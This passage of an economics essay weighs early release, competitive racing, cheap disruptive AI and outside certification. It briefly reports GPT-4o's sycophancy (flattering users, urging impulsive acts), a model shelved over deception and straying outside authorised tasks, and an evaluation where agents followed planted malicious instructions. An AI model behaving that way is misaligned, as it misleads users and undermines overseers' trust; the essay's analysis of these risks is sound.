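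The same is true in the testing example. Suppose that repairs after release cost nothing and prevent 60% of the harm that the remaining faults would cause. The best testing time for society then drops from 7.2 weeks to 1.9, and the total cost from $12.9 million to $7.7 million. If repairs prevent more than 71% of the harm, immediate release is best.

Companies that host their own software have an even stronger reason to release early, according to *Patching the Cloud* (2015). The paper compares vendors that run the software for their customers, as most AI providers do, with vendors whose customers run it themselves. Hosting vendors pay a larger share of the costs of defects, which in the testing example would make them more careful. In the paper's model, they still release earlier, with more defects, and patch a smaller proportion of them. Hosting is also more profitable, so a firm can pay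 more for its mistakes and still be better off making them. Even so, fewer defects may remain after patching than would be best for society.

Competition may also make companies repair faults faster. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, compared security flaws that affected different numbers of software vendors and measured how long each vendor took to release a patch. They found that vendors patched faster because of competition from direct rivals, and also because of vendors in other markets whose products shared the flaw. One likely reason is that the first vendor to publish a fix also alerts attackers to the same flaw in other vendors' products.

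A later study, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Arrah-Marie, 2024), found a different pattern in web browser patches from 2009 to 2018. Vendors in more concentrated markets could be quicker to fix flaws, although the benefit weakened when one vendor became too dominant. Browsers are free and earn money from advertising, so they may be a better guide to free chatbots than to software that businesses pay for.

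Both studies measure how quickly companies repair faults, not how many faults there were at release. A company that patches quickly may have more faults to patch because it released early, as the stronger firm does in the 2003 model.

### Which AI faults a patch can repair

Most of the leading AI models run on computers that the provider controls, so a single change can reach every user. OpenAI needed such a change in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company finished rolling out the update on a Friday and had recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring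 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback was quick, but it could not reverse any decisions that people had already made on the model's advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to do something they regretted, 5,000 people would have been affected. A patch costs less per user in a large market, but more people can be harmed before it arrives.

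Repairing a fault later also depends on the provider learning about it. Users could recognise flattery within days, but a research tool that leaves out one important source in a thousand could run for years before anyone noticed. The repair might take an afternoon, but most of the harm would already have happened.

Developers who release open-weight models give up the ability to repair every copy, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. They can publish a better version but cannot make people install it or delete the old one. Bengio and colleagues describe fundamental limits on how thoroughly developers can safeguard such models.

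Even on the provider's own computers, fixing a model is less precise than fixing ordinary software. A programmer can often trace a bug to particular lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from its training as a whole. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to GPT-4o, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Retraining a model to remove one fault can cause another, so the repaired model needs testing too. Restoring the old version avoids this risk, but it only helps if that version did not have the original fault.

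The harm also has to be reversible. A company can repay a customer whose refund was wrong and may be able to restore a deleted database from a backup, but it cannot undo an injury or take back confidential records that an agent has published. OpenAI applies a similar test to severe risks. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk gets priority only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Early release is much easier to defend for a hosted writing assistant whose users read every draft than for an agent that can make payments or control machinery unsupervised.

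### An experiment on racing

Askell and colleagues argued that when one company cuts testing, its competitors have a reason to do the same. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave this way in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

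*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists the game's exact payoffs. The player in front at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. In each round, a Safe player also earns 1 point if the other plays Safe and 0.6 if the other plays Unsafe. An Unsafe player earns 2.4 points if the other plays Safe and 2 if the other plays Unsafe. The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk, which is 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

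In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins the prize outright. Even in the highest-risk group, the chance of a setback is only 10%, so that player's expected score is about 99 points, while the careful player gets 8.6. A player who trusts the other to be careful can therefore lose the race because of a single Unsafe move by the other.

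The results supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. Participants played Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that participants were more likely to play Unsafe when they were behind or when their opponent had just played it. In the baseline case of the fullest analysis, the odds were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent played Unsafe.

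The evidence for an effect of being behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). It applied to players who had previously chosen Safe. For those who had just played Unsafe, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction.

The rules may also explain part of it. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback, so a player who is behind has little to lose from a risky move. An AI company in second place has no such protection, because its product can harm people whether or not it leads the market. The response to an opponent's unsafe move is the more robust result, although it too came from a search after the planned tests had failed.

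Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play the same game. The models responded very differently to risk and to their opponents, and some could repeat the rules but lost track of the score. Their choices therefore don't help much in predicting what companies will do.

### When two firms can slow down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two firms that care only about profit could keep to a safer pace without a government to enforce it. In their model, each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

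A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. Suppose the two firms start level with each other and with safety research. They do at least as well by keeping pace with safety research as by racing forever if racing carries an effective disaster risk of at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). If α is 30% a year, β is 20% and *g* is 0.5, that threshold is 5% a year. Below it, both firms would rather race, even if they trusted each other completely.

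In the model, racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low, and pacing is the only one when risk is high. At intermediate risk, both are stable, so two firms may race simply because each expects the other to. Pacing can survive without a contract because a firm that pulls ahead provokes its rival into racing to catch up. That threat works only if the rival can see the firm pulling ahead. When firms can hide new capabilities until release, cheating becomes more attractive because a cheating firm can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

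*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing that also appear in the testing example. Each lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and each gains commercially from arriving before the others. Gan imagines three labs going from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the probability of a catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 4%.

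On average, the commercial contest accounts for 65% of that gap in risk, or 44% if the starting probability is 25% instead of 75%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so these figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. In the model, labs also race harder when there are more of them, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab.

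None of this work includes a buyer who misjudges a product. The two economic models concern a disaster that hits every firm, and the experiment concerns a setback that hits only the player who took the risk. Ordinary unreliability is different from both. An AI agent that gets refunds wrong doesn't end its rivals' profits and may send them customers. So the shared danger that can hold two firms back in Fudenberg and Koh's model is missing, unless one company's failures make customers distrust all AI agents.

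### Release decisions at OpenAI

AI companies have strong financial reasons to release early. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars. The companies were under pressure to justify those valuations with ever better models, and some customers could switch to cheaper open-weight ones. It is hard to measure from outside how much such pressure affects release dates, because companies announce delays but outsiders usually learn of shortened tests only through leaks.

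In April 2025, sources told the *Financial Times* that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but got only days for OpenAI's newer o3 model, according to *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* (2025), The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report. The sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com article. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 only a week before that model's release.

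OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can make testing both shorter and more effective. If the firm in the example bore all of the harm, and automation let it halve the remaining harm every week instead of every four weeks, it would test for 3.8 weeks instead of 7.2 and release a product with a quarter as much harm left in it. But the newspaper's sources also described less thorough tests and too few resources, which automation does not explain. They were mainly worried about people misusing the models, for example to make biological weapons, rather than about everyday reliability.

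In the same month, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause shows that OpenAI considers a rival's behaviour a legitimate reason to lower a safeguard, though not that it has ever done so.

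OpenAI released the GPT-4o update at about this time. By its own account, its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It chose to launch based on the users' approval despite the experts' impressions. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

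The account mentions no competitor or deadline, so it is poor evidence of a race. It fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory better, since OpenAI could measure approval but had no measure of the quality that failed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Even when nobody is rushing, commercial pressure can lead a company that wants satisfied users to trust their first reactions too much.

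Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Both are closely related to reliability, in the sense that failures are bounded and predictable, which makes this the most relevant case for ordinary buyers.

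Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people debated the matter at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

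OpenAI gave up an entire release, so companies do not always yield to competitive pressure. The decision may also have been good business, because a deceptive agent could have driven away more customers than a delay. The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

### Anthropic's changed promise and its pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced that approach. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says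 of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The policy explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version: tests could not determine whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

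This is the clearest statement by an AI company that competition limits what it will promise. It is not evidence that Anthropic tested any particular model less. The policy says the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", and it adds regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling. Gan's model supports it only in part, because one lab's restraint still lowers the risk there, though not by much. But the model assumes that all labs are equally careful, whereas Anthropic fears that a pause would hand the lead to careless ones.

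Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down on its own. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

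The pause shows that a leading company will sometimes accept lost sales even when no law or agreement binds its rivals. But the pause is meant to prevent misuse, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would hold back a model that was merely unreliable. Anthropic also decides for itself when the filters are good enough, and each model a rival releases in the meantime makes waiting more expensive.

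## When buyers knowingly choose the cheaper, less reliable product

A buyer may choose an AI system knowing that it makes more mistakes than the alternative. A shop that sells second-hand camera parts abroad, for instance, can have a machine translate its 4,000 listings for a few dollars. A human translator would make fewer errors but charge more than the parts earn. Nobody has deceived the shop, and it would be worse off if a regulator banned the cheap translation.

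Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, built a theory of how small firms overtake large ones on purchases like this. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, describe a process that, at the low end of a market, runs as follows:

1. Established firms keep improving their products for their most demanding and profitable customers, until the products offer more than other customers need.
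2. A new firm sells those other customers a product that is worse but cheaper and good enough for them.
3. The established firms put up little resistance, because they earn more from the demanding customers.
4. The new firm improves its product until mainstream customers find it acceptable, and they switch.

A disruptive product can also sell first to people who previously bought nothing, like the camera shop. In the late 1970s, school librarians bought cheap personal copiers. They could not afford a Xerox machine and had been using carbon paper. This definition of "disruption" is narrower than the everyday one. Christensen and his co-authors deny that Uber disrupted the taxi business, because riders rarely thought its service was worse.

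In low-end disruption, buyers know the product is worse and accept that for the lower price. This differs from adverse selection and quality shading, which both depend on buyers not seeing the difference in quality.

If the fourth step holds, quality also recovers without a regulator. Christensen and colleagues explain that new firms improve their products to escape price competition with each other. Several cheap entrants usually arrive together, and they can all profit while the established firms still serve the low end at high prices. Once the established firms leave, the entrants can only undercut each other, so they need a product good enough for richer customers. But those customers reward only the improvements they can see, so an entrant moving upmarket with an AI agent might raise its benchmark scores without fixing its rare failures.

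### When extra reliability stops being worth its price

In *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002), Ron Adner explained that each buyer has a minimum standard, below which a product is useless at any price. Buyers still value improvements above that standard, but each improvement is worth less to them than the one before, so price matters more and more.

Cutting failures from 100 in 1,000 tasks to 10 prevents 90 failures, while the next tenfold cut prevents only 9. The Princeton University researchers expect each tenfold cut to be about as hard as the last. If they are right, each cut costs about the same but is worth a tenth as much as the one before, so every buyer reaches a point where the next cut isn't worth paying for.

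That point depends on how much a failure costs the buyer. Suppose a cheap agent costs $50 per 1,000 tasks and fails on 20 of them, while a reliable one costs $400 and fails on 2. A year later, the cheap agent fails on 6 at the same price. The table shows each agent's price plus the cost of its failures.

| Use | Cost of one failure | Cheap agent | Reliable agent | Cheap agent a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
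| Product descriptions | $2 | $90 | $404 | $62 |
| Restaurant bookings | $15 | $350 | $430 | $140 |
| Airline refunds | $60 | $1,250 | $520 | $410 |
| Insurance claims | $500 | $10,050 | $1,400 | $3,050 |

At first, only buyers whose failures cost less than about $19 choose the cheap agent. A year later the limit is $87.50, and the airlines switch too. Even if the reliable provider halved its failures, it would still lose the airlines, because their total would only fall to $460, so its natural response is to concentrate on insurers.

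Every buyer in the table chooses correctly, and competition makes all but the insurers better off. *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition*, by Adner and Peter Zemsky, presents a model with a similar result, in which prices fall and social welfare rises when a new technology moves beyond its niche and competes for mainstream customers. In the table, however, the airline knows both failure rates. A real airline would have to check a few thousand tasks from each agent to distinguish 2 failures in 1,000 from 6.

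### Testing the theory on its own examples

Scholars disagree about how often real markets follow Christensen's steps. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh took 77 examples from two of Christensen's books and questioned at least one expert on each, without mentioning disruption until the end of the conversation. Their results appeared in 2015 in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*. By the experts' judgement, the four elements of the theory that they tested were present in the following shares of cases:

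- established firms were steadily improving their products in 69%;
- those firms offered, or were likely to offer, more than customers needed in 22%;
- they were capable of responding to the newcomer in 61%;
- they floundered because of it in 62%.

Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four elements. Most lacked the second, that products had exceeded customers' needs, which was present in just 17 cases. When asked whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, one doctor replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?"

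According to experts, computer animation replaced hand animation because drawing by hand was too expensive. Studios may have wanted everything hand animation offered and still preferred to save money. This is a serious problem for Christensen's version of disruption theory, which requires buyers to have more quality than they need, but a smaller one for Adner's, which has no such requirement.

The survey is more troubling for anyone who expects cheap products to improve until they catch up. In 2003, Christensen and Michael Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray imaging. X-ray tomography and magnetic resonance imaging improved faster than ultrasound, which ended up in specialised uses such as prenatal care. A cheap AI system could likewise remain worse than more expensive ones for as long as people use it.

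Christensen's defenders disputed the test. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman), Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere counted more than 40 earlier articles that had tested the theory. He also objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. The number of experts matters less than it seems, because more than 20 of them would have to be wrong in the same direction for even half of the cases to show overshoot. That could happen if people are reluctant to call any product too good.

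*Disruptive Innovation* (2018), a review that Christensen co-wrote, offers evidence that the theory can predict outcomes. Forecasts that Christensen and colleagues published in 2004 proved correct in four of six industries. Researchers who did not know the results also classified 48 ventures inside the chipmaker Intel, and the theory helped predict which survived. Business students became better at picking survivors after learning the basics of the theory. The review acknowledges that the samples were small and the measure of success was crude. About 10% of the ventures survived, so the Intel evidence depends on roughly five successes.

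### Why established firms hesitate

Christensen blamed the way large companies allocate money, which favours projects for existing customers. A simpler explanation is that a cheap new product takes sales from the company's own expensive one. Suppose an established firm earns $10 per customer on its old product and would earn $4 on the new one. If half of the new product's buyers would otherwise have bought the old one, the firm loses $5 on the old product for every $4 it earns on the new one. A newcomer has no old product to lose sales on, so it gains the full $4 from each customer. But if a newcomer is about to take those customers anyway, the established firm has a reason to launch first.

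Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured these opposing forces among makers of hard disk drives, the industry from which Christensen had developed the theory. In a 2013 working paper, Igami reported that only about half of the established makers ever moved to the next, smaller size of disk, and that those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. Igami estimated demand, production costs and the cost of launching a new drive, and then simulated the industry with firms ignoring one incentive at a time.

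Established firms were slower to innovate than newcomers, even though they could develop the new drives more cheaply. Lost sales of their old product explained at least 57% of the gap. Much of what looks like a failure to see the value of a new product may therefore be a decision to protect profits from the old one. The estimate comes from one industry and depends on the model, and the figure was 51% in the paper's 2013 version.

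The large AI providers have not abandoned the low end in this way. Google and OpenAI sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025. Cheap AI also competes with more expensive human work, where the established suppliers are translation agencies and call centres.

### Machine translation

Machine translation is a clear case of a product that created a market despite being worse than the human alternative. Few sellers would have paid a person to translate an online listing for a used lens. According to research described by Fortune (2026), an early AI feature that translated eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. The figure measures sales rather than translation quality, but buyers and sellers evidently preferred imperfect translations to none.

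Machine translation later improved. Wu and colleagues reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that Google's move to neural networks in 2016 cut errors on simple, isolated sentences by an average of 60%. Companies also began using machine translation for documents they used to send to professional translators.

The wording of early machine translations was often comical, so everyone involved knew they were rough, but they knew much less about whether any particular sentence was accurate. Readers who need a translation can't check it against the original, so they notice awkward phrases but miss mistakes that read fluently. As the systems became more fluent, readers lost awkward wording as one of the few signs that a translation might be wrong.

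### Call centres

The effect of AI on call centres is less clear. In May 2026, Fortune reported two reasons the industry might hold up against AI chatbots. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, argued that AI translation makes it easier to hire workers across language barriers. Others thought AI's weaknesses would keep people in their jobs.

Job numbers do not measure the quality of help callers get, but Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has reported on both. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said customers were as satisfied as with human agents and made 25% fewer repeat enquiries. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality".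 Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person, and kept the assistant for routine questions.

If Klarna believed its own figures in 2024, it thought it was getting the same quality for less, although the story is often told as one of a company knowingly buying something worse. An average satisfaction score can stay high when quick answers to easy questions please most customers, even if people with disputed payments can't get them resolved. Klarna took more than a year to act on this problem, even with millions of conversations to learn from. A small firm with 50 chats a day would probably take longer. Part of the later recovery in quality came from hiring people rather than from improvements to the cheaper product.

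### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are cheap because anyone can download and run them, which lets many companies compete to host the same model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 and charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words). OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 matched o1 in mathematics and was about four points behind on a set of difficult science questions, a gap most buyers could easily accept for the lower price.

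In a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how agents reacted to malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. Agents built on a later version of R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. The centre has a national interest in the comparison, but the gap is large. Buyers who compared prices and mathematics scores knew they were choosing a slightly less capable model, but not how much less secure it was.

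Models have since become more capable, and the best open-weight ones now trail the leading closed ones by some months. Buyers have less evidence about the reliability of open-weight models, because the Princeton University study covered only models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But if a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody can secretly downgrade it, so the company's test results stay valid until it changes something itself.

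### The case for not waiting

A product with known faults may do more good now than a better one would later. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report for RAND, a US research institute. They compared a policy that allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies that wait for a 75% or 90% improvement. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios for the United States.

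In one scenario, people can buy self-driving cars in 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, drive 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them and adopt them faster, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070. Across 500 scenarios, early introduction saved more lives in the short run in most and in the long run in all.

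Hardly any of this benefit comes from the first cars being 10% safer. If road deaths held at 37,000 a year, roughly the level when RAND wrote, and adoption rose in a straight line, cars introduced in 2020 that stayed 10% safer would save about 89,000 lives by 2070. Waiting until 2040 to introduce cars that were already 90% safer would save about 400,000 by then. Both figures are lower than RAND's method would give because they leave out growth in travel.

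The argument therefore depends on the cars improving quickly after launch, and on road use causing that improvement. RAND's reason to expect this is that the software learns from experience, which small test fleets gather slowly. If engineers could make the same progress with simulations and test fleets, waiting would do less harm. The researchers did not estimate how fast the cars would learn. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, state that the model's user supplies the assumptions about the rates of improvement and adoption and how far owners can upgrade older cars. "All scenarios" means all the combinations of these assumptions that the researchers tried.

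RAND's account also raises two practical difficulties. A backlash after one crash could halt the industry, so Kalra thought the right moment was probably somewhere between slightly better than human and nearly perfect. And nobody had an accepted way to tell whether a car had reached any given standard. A 10% advantage is especially hard to prove. For an 80% chance of showing it from deaths alone, at 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 45 billion miles, which at Waymo's 2025 pace would take almost four centuries. Counting injuries and minor crashes would be far quicker, but a car that has fewer minor crashes does not necessarily have fewer fatal ones. (Kalra's husband ran a company developing autonomous vehicles, which RAND disclosed, saying that neither he nor the company had influenced the report.)

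The argument applies best to AI systems whose faults users notice and report quickly, such as coding assistants, and least well to those whose faults stay hidden, such as tools that give legal advice to lay people. RAND's cars were also safer from the first day than what they replaced. Deploying a chatbot that makes more mistakes than the human agents it replaces needs a different justification, such as a lower price or help for people who would otherwise get none.

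In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, accepts lower total harm as a starting point but not as the final answer. One reason is that total harm can fall while the risk to pedestrians rises. To use invented numbers, suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths, 80 of them people in cars and 20 of them pedestrians. If automated cars reduced the first figure to 60 but raised the second to 30, total deaths would fall by 10%. Buyers would be safer, but pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase, would be 50% more likely to die. In testimony to a US House committee, Koopman (2023) warned that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety at the expense of other road users.

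### When someone else bears the errors

Deployers of AI systems are often in the position of the car buyers. Suppose that when the airline's refund agent fails, the airline loses only $6 of the $60 cost, in staff time and goodwill, and the passenger loses the other $54, in money and hours on the phone. The airline's total cost is then $170 with the original cheap agent and $412 with the reliable one, so it chooses the cheap one, knowing exactly how often that agent fails. Including passengers' losses, the total is $1,250 with the cheap agent and $520 with the reliable one.

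Lower fares would not fully compensate passengers for the extra failures. Even if competition forced the airline to pass on its whole saving, passengers would get back about 24 cents per refund request, while the extra failures cost them an average of 97 cents. Passengers who could see both numbers would turn the offer down, but they buy tickets without knowing the chatbot's failure rate, which the airline knew when it chose the chatbot.

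A patient is in a similar position but has even less chance of finding out. Suppose a clinic buys the cheaper of two systems for writing up consultations, knowing that it omits details more often. The clinic saves money every month. If the system omits a drug allergy, the patient may learn of it years later from a different doctor, and perhaps nobody will trace the omission to the software. The clinic could make the cheaper system safe by having doctors check each note. If the doctors are too busy to read the notes properly, the clinic is saving money partly by putting the patient at risk.

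When a landlord buys a cheap screening tool that wrongly marks a reliable applicant as a risk, the applicant bears the harm, and the landlord loses almost nothing as long as someone else wants the flat. Even a careful landlord will not discover the mistake, because the rejected applicant never moves in. This harm is an externality, so better information alone would not remove it. An airline passenger who knew the failure rate of the airline's chatbot could book with a competitor, but an applicant could avoid the screening tool only by finding a landlord who does not use it, which is hard in a city where flats are scarce.

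## Certification by outside testers

A clinic needs about 250 hours of work to check that a note-writing system fails less than once in 1,000 notes. If 500 clinics each run that test, they spend 125,000 hours learning much the same thing. An outside tester could do the work once and let the provider advertise the result. Certification is such a tester's statement that a product meets a specified standard.

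### How a certificate restores the reward for quality

In the earlier clinic example, a good AI tool was worth $100,000 a year and a bad one $20,000, and the vendor of a good tool needed $70,000 to stay in the market. Suppose half of the tools are bad, and a tester passes all the good ones and some of the bad ones.

| Share of bad tools that pass | Chance that a certified tool is good | Most a clinic will pay for it | Does the good vendor stay? |
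|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $100,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 91% | $92,700 | Yes |
| 30% | 77% | $81,500 | Yes |
| 60% | 62.5% | $70,000 | Barely |
| 100% | 50% | $60,000 | No |

The test can be quite poor and still keep good vendors in business, but a tester that passes more than 60% of bad tools is no better than none. The certificate also discourages quality shading, because a vendor whose hidden cuts make its tool fail the test can charge only $20,000.

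Certification works only if the standard measures the failures that hurt buyers. Enough buyers also have to act on the certification mark, which in Zhang, Li and Bao's model means being able to understand it. And the tester has to lose more by lying than it gains, which is difficult to ensure because the seller usually pays the tester and may switch to another after a bad result.

Klein and Leffler's reasoning about sellers applies to testers too. Suppose a tester earns $9 million a year from products that should pass and could earn another $1 million by passing some that should fail. At 5% interest, the $9 million a year is worth $180 million today. If exposure would end the business, a 0.6% chance of exposure per year is enough to keep the tester honest. If exposure would cost it a tenth of its business, the chance has to be at least 5.6%. But if $9 million of the $10 million comes from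 one client whose product should fail, the chance has to be at least 45%, even if exposure would end the business. A tester that depends on one large client is therefore a poor choice, however good its reputation.

### Voluntary marks and approval before sale

When certification is voluntary, uncertified products stay on the market. A shop that wants 4,000 listings translated for a few dollars can still buy a cheap, uncertified system. Where the law requires approval before sale, vendors cannot legally sell the shop an unapproved system.

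Mandatory approval by a regulator does not depend on buyers checking for it, and it can protect people who are not buyers. A landlord who loses nothing when a screening tool wrongly rejects a tenant has little reason to look for a voluntary certification mark, but could not buy a tool that the regulator had refused to approve.

A tester whom sellers choose and pay has a reason to be lenient, but official approval tends to be too slow. An official who approves a harmful product can expect a scandal, while people who would have benefited from a delayed product usually never find out that the delay hurt them.

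### Electrical goods

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, is the standard example of a private certification mark that worked. UL tests samples of a product for faults that cause real harm, such as overheating, which starts fires, and exposed live parts, which electrocute people. It then sends inspectors to the factory unannounced to check that production still matches the sample.

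Few people who buy a toaster look for a certification mark, but large retailers ask for it, electrical codes call for tested equipment, and US workplace rules require many electrical products to have approval from a recognised laboratory. In practice, the voluntary mark has become close to compulsory for many goods.

It is hard to say how many fires the UL mark has prevented, because wiring and materials improved over the same period. The mark also couldn't stop a manufacturer that was determined to cheat. A New Jersey court found that the circuit breaker maker Federal Pacific Electric had knowingly sold UL-labeled breakers that nobody had properly tested against UL's standards.

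### Drug approval after 1962

From 1938, US drug companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required companies to show in controlled studies that a drug worked. The FDA then reviewed the drugs that had gone on sale under the old rules. By 1984, it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or 31%. Doctors had been prescribing many of them for years, which suggests that they had not learned from use alone which drugs worked.

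The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the law did more harm than good. The number of new drugs fell from roughly 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year in the eight years after. Peltzman's model predicted that the number would have stayed about the same without the law, so he attributed the whole drop to it. He estimated that the net effect on consumers was like a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

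Later work supports a smaller effect. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had lighter rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened in the United States without the American law, the law accounts for a further halving, which is still a large reduction.

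Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is easier to dispute. He inferred how much money people had wasted on useless drugs from how sales changed as doctors gained experience with them. That method works if a drug's effectiveness is an experience quality, but the FDA's review suggests that it was often a credence quality. In *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (2007), the legal scholar Ariel Katz argued that requiring proof of effectiveness protects the market for good drugs, since companies would have less reason to develop them if buyers could not tell them from useless ones. The requirement could have this effect and still reduce the number of new drugs, but a count of new drugs cannot show how many of the missing ones would have worked.

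An approval rule for AI would have similar drawbacks, and they would probably be larger because an AI product can become obsolete during a six-month delay. But the 1962 law gave companies a reason to find out whether their drugs worked.

### Four failures

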